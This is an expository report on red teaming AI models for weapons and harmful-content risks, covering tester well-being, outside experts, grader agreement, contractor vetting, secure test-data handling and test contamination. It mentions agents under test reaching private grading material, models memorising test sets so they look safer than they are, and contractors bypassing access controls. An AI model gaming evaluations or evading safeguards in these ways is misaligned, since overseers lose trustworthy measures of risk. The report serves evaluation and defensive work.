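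Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, drawing on research on other occupations, that taking an active part in something distressing is particularly damaging. They cite studies in which American veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after the researchers allowed for how much violence the veterans had seen. The comparison is distant because testers know that they are hurting nobody. In a closer parallel, volunteers who gave electric shocks to a learner in virtual reality showed physical signs of stress although they knew that she was not real. The response was weaker but still present when she communicated only by text. The experiment makes it plausible that role-play with a chatbot can affect a tester, but it does not show how long the effect lasts or whether it can lead to lasting illness.

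### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Employers can choose from many safeguards, but none of these studies randomly assigned them to some testers and not others. The evidence is mostly what workers found helpful and findings from similar jobs.

**Warnings and opt-outs.** Ganguli and colleagues told crowdworkers what they might see, let attackers choose their own topics and let reviewers preview each conversation and skip it. The low distress scores are encouraging, but the project combined so many precautions that it is unclear which of them worked. Opting out also depends on the worker's position, and Gillespie and colleagues note that a company's own employees may not be able to refuse a request to red-team.

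When some staff refuse work, others may have to do it. A woman interviewed by Ren and colleagues said that her company's AI pornography team was originally mostly men. Men who complained of discomfort moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave all the team's work to women, whom they thought more stable and less likely to quit. This is largely one person's account of one company, but it shows why an employer should check who ends up doing refused work.

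**Rotation and shorter sessions.** The AURA correlations give some reason to limit both weekly hours and the length of unbroken sessions. Pendse and colleagues also recommend varied assignments, based on advice for social workers, whose compassion can wear out if they see the same kind of case every day. One of Ofcom's interviewees said that red teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content. Ofcom gives this as a reason people miss or misjudge harmful material, so it concerns accuracy, not distress. It is also one person's estimate and can't justify a general limit. An employer could easily check it by giving reviewers some items twice, early and late in a project, and comparing their answers.

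Trust-and-safety professionals advised Anthropic to pay for time instead of setting quotas, which add stress. The company paid its reviewers at least $20 an hour, but it paid most of the attackers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Some attackers responded by reusing the same template, which made the data worse. Hourly pay does not remove all pressure. People in the AURA study felt pushed to work long hours whether managers measured their time or the amount they reviewed, and they wanted the severity of the content to count too.

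**Blurred images.** In Snap's exercise, the platform blurred explicit images until a tester chose to reveal them. Zhang and colleagues found that people who worked longer without a break rated blurring, and especially blocking faces, as more useful. These ratings don't show whether the tools reduced distress. One worker needed unfiltered images to understand the context, and 24 of the 67 respondents could turn off video but never did. Blurring also helps little with text, which eight of the nine red teamers handled.

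Some testers in the AURA interviews used prompts from a prepared list. One found it reassuring to think "I didn't come up with this". A prepared list reduces the guilt of inventing prompts, but the tester still has to read the replies. It also limits the test to attacks that somebody has already thought of, so it is better for retesting known weaknesses than for finding new ones.

Software can sort a model's replies so that people read fewer of them. Ofcom cites OpenAI research in which software labelled content about as well as lightly trained moderators but worse than experienced ones. One developer told Ofcom that its classifiers had mistaken belly buttons for sexual content. False alarms like this waste time, but missing a harmful reply makes the model look safer than it is.

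To build such a tool, people must first label harmful examples, which one of Ren's interviewees called a chicken-and-egg problem. Automation may also leave people with less material to review, but Pendse and colleagues expect what remains to be more extreme. Gillespie and colleagues fear that employers will spend less on well-being once the human work is harder to see. An employer that introduces automatic review should therefore record both the number and the severity of the items each person still sees.

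One worker in the AURA study found a video course on coping strategies helpful, and others wanted a franker description of the job before they started. Pendse and colleagues also suggest two practices from theatre. Actors "de-role" by doing something that separates them from the character, and they debrief by talking about how the part felt. A tester could use a separate computer account for attacks, log out of it at the end of each session, and then talk to colleagues about how the work felt as well as the technique. This is sensible and easy to adopt, but the evidence for it comes from actors rather than testers.

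All 67 respondents in the AURA survey had access to professional support, such as therapy, but only 48 used it, including five of the nine red teamers. In other studies, some moderators avoided counselling because they feared that the counsellor would report them to their employer, and others because they didn't want to traumatise the counsellor. Gillespie and colleagues therefore criticise organisers who call a red-teaming event safe because nobody used the therapists on call.

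Pendse and colleagues cite a survey in which content moderators were less distressed if they talked to colleagues or had mental health services available. Those who used the services were not significantly less distressed, but people in the worst state may be the most likely to seek counselling, so this does not show that counselling fails. The survey suggests that employers should give testers paid time to talk to one another as well as access to mental health services, though non-disclosure agreements can make such conversations difficult.

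### Should senior staff do the work?

Besides knowing more, senior staff are better placed to turn down a task or insist on a break, and as established employees they are more likely to have health cover. Developers may also find them harder to ignore. One tester told Ren and colleagues that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. In a government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. A red team with more authority might have resisted such pressure.

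These studies mostly document the opposite practice. Ren's interviewees were 26 years old on average, and more than half had under a year's experience of red teaming. One red team consisted entirely of four part-time interns. Anthropic's early attackers were crowdworkers, and most of the people in the AURA study regarded content work as an entry-level job. These findings don't show who handles the most dangerous material. Ren's interviewees worked mainly on subjects such as online shopping, education and social media, and companies may staff weapons tests quite differently.

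These studies also do not show that experience protects people. A participant in AURA reported becoming hardened to harmful content but worried that this could cloud one's judgement, and another felt both hardened and hypersensitive. Reviewers who are less upset may still be harmed, and they may be worse at recognising what would shock an ordinary user. Comparing veterans with newcomers would not show whether experience protects people, because those who cope badly tend to leave, and once enough of them have left, the remaining staff would look resilient even if experience had protected nobody. The man who introduced Ren's interviewee to the pornography team, for example, had resigned, saying that the images had affected his sex life. A fair study would follow new testers, including those who quit, over several years.

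Judgement and authority are therefore better reasons for using senior staff than any protection seniority offers against the effects of the material. An organisation could have senior staff settle disputed cases and decide what to do with the results, without assuming that they can safely read everything.

### The cost of relying on a few people

If an exercise needs 1,000 hours of reviewing, ten people must each do 100 hours, five times the saturation point that Ofcom's interviewee described. Limiting each person to 20 hours would protect them better, but it would take 50 people and raise the illustrative chance of a leak from 4.9% to 22%.

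Keeping the team small often doesn't conflict with protecting staff from distress, because the material that would help an attacker most is often not the material that upsets people. For a pathogen protocol, a manager can keep the team small and guard mainly against fatigue. For violent propaganda that contains no technical secrets, more people can share the work in short shifts. The hard cases are both useful to an attacker and upsetting, such as a conversation that combines a credible attack plan with graphic violence. For these, the only acceptable approach may be to use a small team, limit hours strictly and accept a slower test.

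Small expert teams may also think too much alike. One of Ren's interviewees said that testers who know how colleagues trained a model become less creative, because they look for faults that follow from the training. To counter this, developers can bring in outside specialists, or they can have a wide range of employees suggest characters, slang and situations while a few trained people run the prompts and read the replies. The second arrangement loses some of the skill of red teaming, because the people who suggest ideas cannot adjust them in response to the model's replies, but it is still better than relying on the same few engineers to imagine every kind of user.

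Restricting sensitive content to senior staff can also send most of it to people with less protection. Senior staff time is expensive, so a company may keep the final decisions in-house and pay a contractor to do most of the reading. Gillespie and colleagues describe growing efforts to move red teaming to outside vendors, often overseas, where workers have fewer protections and less job security. One person in the AURA study said that well-being sessions "are not for vendors". Pendse and colleagues retell the case of a content moderator who lacked the insurance to pay for a psychiatrist and had to ask her company's full-time employees for money to see one.

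Defenders of outsourcing can point out that small developers cannot afford a permanent red team, and that a specialist firm may know more than they do about looking after reviewers. These are reasons to outsource under a contract that protects the reviewers. It can require hourly pay, a real right to refuse, limits on exposure and confidential counselling, and the developer can ask for records of hours and staff turnover. Enforcing these terms across several countries is harder than writing them, particularly when non-disclosure agreements discourage workers from complaining. The vendor's staff also add to the risk of a leak. A developer with ten trusted employees and 190 contract reviewers has given 200 people access, even if its policy restricts the work to senior staff.

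## Outside domain experts

Developers hire contractors mainly to get more workers. They also bring in domain experts, who specialize in subjects related to the harm, such as virology or terrorism, rather than in AI.

### What experts can do that AI staff cannot

An engineer testing whether a model would help with a biological weapon is likely to ask directly how to make one. A virologist would ask about problems that come up in real work, such as an experiment that keeps failing, and would know which part of the answer to pursue. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's own science fellows joined the red team for the first time and found they needed their knowledge of the subject to word questions that would get useful answers.

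Dangerous answers can also look dull. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that causing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information, rather than getting one harmful-sounding reply. A layperson may miss a dry remark that removes a real obstacle, and may also flag lurid text that is of no practical use.

The hardest task is telling a correct protocol from a plausible but wrong one. An expert who tested Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, reported that it had suggested technical solutions "which would actually guarantee failure". In a separate trial of that model, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates but no weapons background to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The marking scheme listed 18 critical errors, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Biologists who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for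 those who used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and the best protocol contained two. Someone who could not spot the errors might have judged many of these protocols ready to use.

An expert's ability to spot errors doesn't extend far beyond their own subject, so a virologist may be little better than a layperson at marking a chemistry answer. Several testers of Mythos Preview concluded that the model helps most in subjects the user knows least about, but one warned that people may simply fail to notice errors outside their field.

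### From choosing the threat to repeatable tests

Work with outside experts starts with deciding which threats to test for. In 2023 Anthropic and its biosecurity experts first defined which information was dangerous, how an attacker would combine it, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers had to be before they mattered. They also had to decide who the attacker was. Zhang surveyed the published safety policies of 12 developers and found little consistency in how they describe the attacker. For CBRN weapons, Amazon's policy mentions "a non-subject matter expert", Microsoft's mentions people with doctorates as well as people of medium skill, and those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia do not describe an attacker at all. Zhang proposes specifying six attributes in advance: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Without such a profile, an expert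 may ask specialist questions and so measure how much the model helps specialists, when the company wanted to know how much it helps novices.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that OpenAI's staff generally choose the first areas to test, because they have seen the early results, and that outsiders then narrow or widen the list. These areas determine whom to recruit. For GPT-4, OpenAI's priorities included the natural sciences and cybersecurity, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 it gave more weight to experience with misinformation and bias. Anthropic's panel for Mythos Preview had more than a dozen members, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers, and two other experts tested for chemical weapons.

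Vetting should cover recruits' research and business interests as well as their identity and background. Ahmad and colleagues warn that red teamers often have such interests, and that early access to a model can give them an unfair head start. The company also has to settle contracts and data rules before anyone gets access to the model.

Few domain experts know how to use a language model well, so developers pair them with someone who does. Anthropic's biology testing in 2023 took 150 hours over six months, about six hours a week, and the experts spent part of that time learning to converse with the model and bypass its safeguards. In 2026 the Frontier Design Group, an outside partner, paired five biologists with dedicated language model specialists. They had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease, a defensive task that uses similar planning skills.

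The company must also choose which version of the model to give testers, and Ahmad and colleagues describe the trade-offs. An early version without safeguards may be awkward to use and less capable than the finished product. Testing the released product shows how well the safeguards work, but by then the public has it too. A company that wants to measure both abilities and safeguards therefore needs at least two rounds of testing. The interface also affects what testers find. Direct programming access lets them send many prompts, while the consumer product is closer to what an ordinary user would see.

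OpenAI asks each red teamer to record the prompt and the reply, the type of harm, a risk rating and the reasons for that rating. Written reasons let another expert check the judgement. The experts who tested Mythos Preview scored uplift, feasibility and eight abilities whose weakness had limited models in earlier rounds of testing.

Finally, the company tries to turn the findings into tests that it can repeat without the experts. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like the red teamers' own. A language model passed requests to the image generator, and a classifier based on GPT-4 checked whether that model refused or sufficiently rewrote the requests that broke the rules. This works when the company can state the rule clearly. For a laboratory protocol, the expert also has to write the answer key, as SecureBio's experts did for their question sets.

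Repeatable tests matter because a result applies only to the model version that the experts tested. Anthropic ended its 2023 project with more experiments it wanted to run than when it started, and warned that the biological risks might become real within two to three years. By April 2026, it was applying safeguards on the cautious assumption that its models could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons.

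### Kinds of outsider

Specialist organisations can test models from several developers and compare them. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that SecureBio tripled the size of its AI team in 2025. They want evaluations to measure whether a model expands people's ability to do harm, not only what it knows about biology. Faculty, SecureBio's partner on ARES, contributes mainly software and knowledge of models.

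For other harms, Anthropic said in 2024 that it had worked with Thorn on child safety, with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue on election integrity and with the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism on radicalisation. The last two study extremist movements, so they can recognise slogans and recruitment methods that a biologist or an engineer would miss. Experts can still lack legal permission to handle some material, which is why Thorn relies on partners to review abuse images.

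Scientists sometimes know about a danger before the public does. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, used a then-unpublished report on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, as a test case. Biologists tried to predict what would happen if someone released such bacteria. Those who used Claude 3.5 Sonnet were not significantly more accurate than those who used web search, though only ten people had the model and it is now two years old. The design remains useful because a model cannot have memorised an unpublished report, but each report works only once.

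Government bodies can bring in officials with security clearances, who may know what real attackers have tried but may be unable to tell the company why an answer worries them. Anthropic lists red teaming with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) among the biological tests of Claude Opus 4.5, and lists it again for Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 system card also has a section on testing by the UK AI Security Institute.

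| Outsider | What it may see that others may not | What it usually may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist non-profits and firms | Unreleased models from rival developers; their own unpublished questions and answer keys | Classified information |
| Individual scientists | Unpublished findings in their own field | Other testers' results; classified information, unless they hold a clearance |
| Government bodies | Classified information about threats, if their staff hold clearances | Models and internal records that a developer chooses not to share |

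### How far experts agree

Three chemists rated the uplift from Claude Mythos 5.1. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, a 3 on Anthropic's scale of 0 to 4, and the third gave it 0. The median score is 3 and the mean is 2, so the result depends on which average is used.

The chemists rated different outputs, because Anthropic asked experts to rate the scenarios they had each produced with the model. The 0 could therefore reflect a stricter judge or a worse conversation. To find out which, a company would have to give several experts the same transcripts. The template in *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes a statement of how far graders agreed and which kinds of question they agreed on least.

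Studies in medicine give some idea of what such a check would find. For *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether five models had answered clinical questions correctly. They agreed on 80% to 89% of the answers, but average values of Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, were only 0.56 to 0.66. Kappa is calculated as

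κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Raw agreement and kappa differ most when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose that two graders each mark 15% of answers correct. Even if they marked at random, they would agree on 0.15² + 0.85², or 74.5%, of the answers. If they actually agree on 89%, kappa is only 0.57. Chance agreement would also be high in a weapons test where most of the model's replies are useless, so a developer who reports only that its experts agreed on nine replies out of ten has given little evidence that their grading is reliable.

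The physicians agreed much less about how difficult the questions were (0.208 on a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha). Rating uplift or feasibility is probably more like judging difficulty than marking an answer right or wrong, because the expert has to estimate how hard the remaining work would be. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) shows a similar pattern among experts who assessed research papers on microbes and cancer. They disagreed completely on 7.7% of multiple-choice items but on 19.8% of items with a rating scale.

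Disagreement between experts can hide the effect a test is meant to find. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), a very small study, two experts' scores for the same work differed by 0.67 points on average, while the scores of the two kinds of AI system being compared differed by 0.39. Having the same people rate both models helps, because a strict grader will be strict with both. Anthropic did this to some extent in 2026. The biologists who had tested both Mythos 5.1 and its predecessor, Mythos 5, rated the newer model the same or lower.

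### When the model knows more than the grader

Claude Mythos 5.1 scores more than twice as well as expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a virologist may now have to grade answers to questions she would get wrong. Ahmad and colleagues predicted in 2024 that graders would need to know more as models improved.

An expert in this position can reject a good answer because it is unfamiliar or accept a bad one because it is fluent. Answer keys can contain experts' errors too. If 10% of a key is wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, while a model that gives the experts' answers, including their mistakes, scores 100%.

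The crop exercise shows how hard such results are to interpret. Two of the five teams included plant disease specialists, and the other three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The Frontier Design Group and Anthropic concluded that generalists with a model largely overcome their lack of expertise. That may be right, but the graders may also have missed differences that mattered. The specialists had noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that was missing from the model's answers.

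Anthropic ran similar exercises for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results from the company's system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The 15-day figure is a guess, because no comparison team did the work without the model. Mowshowitz, who regularly writes about system cards, agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons but is not convinced that this method will give advance warning of a sudden leap.

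Graders can do better if they look for specific fatal errors, as in the virus protocol trial, instead of giving an overall impression. Developers can also use tasks that software can score. Anthropic and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics did this when they compared models with 57 skilled people on designing RNA sequences. Software scoring avoids the problem, but the task covers only a small part of what a weapon-maker would have to do. Using another model as the grader is riskier, because *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that automated graders can recognise models from their own family and score them more favourably.

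### Testing the case for outsourcing

The strongest argument for outside testing is that outside experts know more about the harm. The company knows more about the model, so it matters that the two work together. Supporters also say that outsiders are more independent and that they spare the company from holding hazardous material, but these arguments are weaker.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that independent experts strengthen trust in the results by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. But the company usually chooses the experts, the threat and the model version, pays for the work, and decides what the ratings mean. Anthropic said it would treat top scores from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, as a meaningful sign that Mythos Preview might be able to help with novel weapons. No expert gave a top score. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that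 August, then changed the threshold for novel weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic had a fair reason for the change, having explained in April that, on a very literal reading, many existing models already met the old wording. Still, a panel of experts cannot restrain a company that can redefine what their scores mean. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders.

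Payment adds to the problem, because a firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to soften its criticism. A fee that doesn't depend on the result and a right to publish would both help. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of an earlier Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research. It had access to non-public material, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's changes. A reviewer in that position can challenge the company's reasoning, unlike a panel that only supplies ratings. The system card for Mythos 5.1 has a section on outside testing of the model's autonomy but no equivalent for chemical and biological risks. Government bodies don't need the fees, but they depend on developers' cooperation and have interests of their own.

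Outsourcing reduces the amount of hazardous material a company holds only if that material stays with the outside partner. A partner can keep its answer keys and send back only scores, much as the National Nuclear Security Administration kept its secrets while checking the nuclear classifier. But the model's replies usually come from the company's own servers, and its engineers need examples of what went wrong to fix the safeguards. Each time the company turns an expert's finding into an automated test, it also brings some of the hazardous knowledge back in-house.

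Outside experts also have limited time. Those in Anthropic's crop exercise had 16 hours, while attackers may have months. The red teamers for Mythos 5.1 also generally worked with an earlier snapshot of the model, which Anthropic considered representative of the final one.

There are also few suitable experts, and small panels can miss a danger that most of the profession would see. Suppose that 60% of all qualified chemists would give a model the top score. If Anthropic applied its rule for Mythos Preview to a panel of three, all three would have to give that score, which would happen about 22% of the time (0.6³). A panel of 12 would need only four top scores and would get them more than 98% of the time. Inviting the same few people back for each new model makes comparisons easier but keeps the same blind spots.

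A partner may let in the wrong person, as well as adding to the risk of a leak. The Next Web reports that between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models on its human-feedback platforms without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admitted that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for example as a red teamer. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging. A model that Anthropic later used to search the transcripts flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming exercises. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

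Separately, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. These cases show that a developer can lose track of who is using its least protected models when it leaves the vetting to someone else. They involved a large contract workforce, so they aren't evidence that small panels of vetted biologists are careless.

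## Secure management of test data

Even a carefully vetted partner can lose a file. Many people handle the prompts, answer keys, replies and experts' notes before this material is deleted, and it can leak at every stage.

### From writing to destruction

| Stage | How the material can leak | Rule that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Authors draft questions on private laptops or ask a public chatbot to check them | Write only on project machines, with no more detail than the test needs |
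| Labelling | A dangerous file without a label ends up in an ordinary folder | Label each file on creation, and treat any unlabelled file as dangerous |
| Storage | A thief or a wrong setting exposes a shared server | Encrypt the files, and keep questions apart from answer keys |
| Access | People can still open files after finishing their part | Give access file by file, with an end date |
| Running the test | The model's host keeps the prompts, or a search tool sends them to another company | Use an account that keeps prompts out of training, and block or record outside searches |
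| Grading | Graders paste replies into emails or into another company's model | Grade inside the same closed system |
| Sharing | A partner's copy is outside the developer's control | Send only scores where they are enough, and otherwise let the partner view but not download |
| Retention and destruction | Backups and forgotten copies outlast the project | Set a deletion date, and destroy the encryption keys as well as the files |

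Test data is easiest to protect while it is being written, because nobody can leak details that were never included. The experts who wrote the marking scheme for Reflection AI's virus trial left out key steps for this reason.

Test questions can leak while a test is running, which is easy to overlook. In the 2025 system card for Claude 4, Anthropic says its models have search and research tools in tests of knowledge. A model that looks up a question sends part of it to whoever runs the search engine. Testers can supply a stored set of web pages instead, though this makes the test less like real use.

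Test data can also leak through the model being tested. Shevlane and colleagues list the model as a possible security threat alongside insiders and outsiders, and in 2026 agents under test reached private grading material. Testers should therefore keep the answer key on a machine the model cannot reach, and compare the model's answers with the key only after the run has ended.

A single trial can involve several organisations. For the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic had groups of eight to ten people spend up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon, some with a version of Claude that had no safeguards. The participants came from two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, and the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. Some of the plans may have been more dangerous than anything in the instructions. If participants work only on machines the developer controls, they at least have no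 copy of the plans to take home.

Destroying test material early makes the results harder to check. A developer needs the questions again for the next model, but seldom needs the old replies once graders have settled their disagreements. However, an outside reviewer who doubts a grade needs to see the reply. One compromise is to keep an encrypted copy of the replies for a fixed period, which can be opened only if two keyholders both agree.

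### Levels of hazard

These rules are too expensive to apply in full to every file, so developers need a way to grade the files. A simple scheme might have four levels:

- Level 1 covers harmless proxy tasks and general science questions, which need only a company's ordinary security.
- Level 2 covers prompts that mention weapons or imitate extremists but contain no technical answers. Only project staff can open them.
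- Level 3 covers answer keys, experts' corrections, correct replies and prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Only named people can read these, and nobody can download them alone.
- Level 4 covers state secrets and unrestricted models with dangerous abilities, which need a separate network or government premises.

A prompt belongs at level 2 only until it draws a correct and dangerous reply, so testers should review the labels after grading. A collection may also need a higher level than any file in it. The American government made a similar argument in its 1979 case against *The Progressive*. According to Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?*, the government conceded that the science was public but said the danger lay in bringing certain concepts together for the first time.

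The scale measures only how much a file would help an attacker, so each file also needs a label that warns of illegal or distressing content.

Biologists grade laboratories by biosafety level, and some biosecurity researchers have proposed similar levels for biological data. Most data would stay open, and controls would apply only to a narrow class that could teach a model what makes a pathogen more dangerous. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) also treats the governance of biological data separately from the governance of AI models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that American agencies grade the models instead, using a scale based on biosafety levels and the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards.

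Developers need to grade both models and data by how dangerous they are. Grading only models would miss laboratory measurements that may be harmless to read but dangerous to train on, and grading only data would miss a model that had worked out something dangerous from harmless sources. Neither kind of grading was designed for test material, where the danger is often in an expert's correction to a single reply.

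### Clearances and the Top Secret test of Claude

State secrets have the strictest rules. American officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage its disclosure could do, with Top Secret reserved for "exceptionally grave damage". Applicants for a security clearance must report past jobs, debts, foreign contacts and any criminal record. Investigators check the answers and may interview people who know the applicant. The process can take months. Even with a clearance, people may see a secret only if they need it for their work. The Energy Department has its own clearances for nuclear secrets. The higher one, called Q, can give access to Top Secret weapons data.

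These rules prevented Anthropic from testing Claude for nuclear risks in the usual way, because the National Nuclear Security Administration could not send classified questions to a company's ordinary servers. But a model is a set of files, so a copy can run on a secure network. Officials can then ask the classified questions and judge the replies there, and neither the questions nor the replies have to leave the network.

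Anthropic says its formal partnership with the agency began in February 2024. Testing started that April with Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, and later covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot that ran until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, in a Top Secret environment. Amazon's cloud business helped prepare Claude for government use. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Amazon had already partnered with the intelligence agencies in 2013 and then built secure computing for classified and top secret data.

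According to the Claude 4 system card, the agency shared "only high-level metrics and guidance" with Anthropic. It also gave the company the list of risk indicators behind the nuclear classifier, at a security classification level that Anthropic has not named. The secret questions, Claude's replies and the experts' reasons for concern about any reply were presumably too sensitive to share.

Anthropic therefore lacked important information about its own model. Suppose the agency reported concerning replies to 8% of its prompts, and new safeguards cut this to 3%. The company would know that the safeguards had helped, but not whether the remaining 3% included the reply most useful to a weapon-maker. Its engineers could not study that reply to find out why the model gave it, so they would have to rely on broad measures such as blocking whole topics, which also affect students and reactor engineers.

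In 2025 the company ran no internal nuclear or radiological tests, so it had no results of its own to compare with the agency's. Under the "born secret" rule, writing a correct answer key for such tests might have created classified information.

Zhang and Henderson think the rule could also apply to a model's weights if the public can retrieve nuclear secrets from them. If the developer can filter the model's replies, perhaps only the replies would be secret. If they are right, a company could hold classified material on ordinary servers without knowing it, and only officials with clearances could find out. The problem is worst for open-weight models, because a developer cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.

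Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has called Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help anyone build a nuclear weapon "security theater". Khlaaf argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. But in 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper using public information, and Zhang and Henderson report that the government classified his work. A model might combine public facts in the same way. The agency tested whether Claude can do this, but Anthropic does not publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether Khlaaf is right.

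The arrangement also made the company dependent on one government agency. In early 2026, after a dispute about military use of Anthropic's technology, President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using it. That March, Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department had begun reviewing all its contracts with the company and its uses of the technology. The outcome does not appear to be public. A company that loses access to such a partner cannot replace it with a commercial firm, because the government decides who may see the secrets.

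Smaller developers may never get such a partner. Zhang and Henderson say informal conversations with officials might work for a handful of big companies, but they want a clear process for everyone else. Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, but the approach is of limited use to a company without the agency's help.

### Contracts and vetted accounts

Most outside testing relies on contracts rather than security clearances. A non-disclosure agreement takes days to sign, while a clearance can take months, but signing an agreement doesn't show whether a tester is trustworthy. The agreement mainly gives the company a right to sue after a leak, which does little to limit the harm if the leaked file is a working protocol. Leaking classified information, by contrast, can lead to prison.

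Vetted accounts add some prevention. The company checks a person's identity, employer and reasons for wanting access, then gives their account permissions that ordinary users lack. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes such a programme, which gives vetted partners working on defences access to advanced biological capabilities. The same approach suits testers, because the company can loosen a safeguard for one team without loosening it for everyone. But a tester may change jobs or share a password after the check, so the permission should expire and the company should keep monitoring the account's use.

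Logs make it possible to check how people used the test data and models, but they create another copy of the dangerous material. Turning them off is worse, as Anthropic found when it had to investigate contractors who had used its models without biological safeguards. A better solution is to keep two logs. The first records who opened which file and when, and the security team can read it freely. The second contains the prompts and replies, and only a few named people can open it, after writing down their reason. Shevlane and colleagues recommend a similar precaution for the computers that run dangerous models, where two people would have to approve every change.

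Commercial rules let the two sides tell each other much more. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave two government institutes versions of its models that ranged from completely unprotected to fully protected. The institutes also received details of how the safeguards worked, lists of known weaknesses and direct access to the classifiers' scores. At critical times the two sides communicated daily. One of the institutes' findings led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of making a single repair. The nuclear agency's high-level guidance would rarely allow such a specific response.

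The documents that Anthropic handed over would be valuable to an attacker, so sharing them worked only because the company trusted the government institutes to protect them. In the nuclear tests, by contrast, the government kept its own secrets from the company.

### Test questions in training data

A leaked test question can end up in the data used to train the next model. The most obvious way is publication, since developers collect much of their training text from the web, but ordinary chatbot use is another. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* notes that Claude 4's training data included conversations from users who had agreed to this, as well as material from paid contractors. For the later Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic says the training data may also include data from feedback or bug reports. A tester who uses an ordinary account and reports a dangerous reply could therefore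 add both the question and the reply to the training data. Contractors are also a risk if the same firm writes both test questions and training examples.

The effect on a score is easy to calculate. If a model would normally get a share *a* of the questions right, and it has memorised the answers to a share *c* of them, it will score

*a* + *c*(1 − *a*).

A model that would have scored 30% on a test will score 44% if it has memorised a fifth of the answers. If the test measures dangerous knowledge, the inflated score makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which may lead to unnecessary safeguards, but if it measures refusals, the model looks safer than it is. A model that normally refuses 60% of harmful requests, but has learned to refuse a particular fifth of the test set, will refuse 68% of the test requests but still only 60% of new ones. Shevlane and colleagues compare deliberate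 training of this kind to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars passed emissions tests but polluted more on the road.

One suggestion is to keep some tests private and limit their overlap with the training data. A much higher score on public questions than on equally difficult private ones suggests that the public ones have leaked. This is hard to detect with small sets. With 100 questions in each set, a 14-point gap, such as 44% against 30%, is barely larger than the 13 points or so that chance could produce.

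Test authors can also put a canary string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. This works only if developers run the search and the string stays with the questions, which it would not in a screenshot or a paraphrase. The Stanford index gives a search for canary strings as an example of what a developer might disclose. Anthropic reported to the index that it removes duplicates and classifies content, but it treats its techniques as proprietary, so an outside author cannot be sure that a canary would work. However, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on decontamination, the removal of test material from training data.

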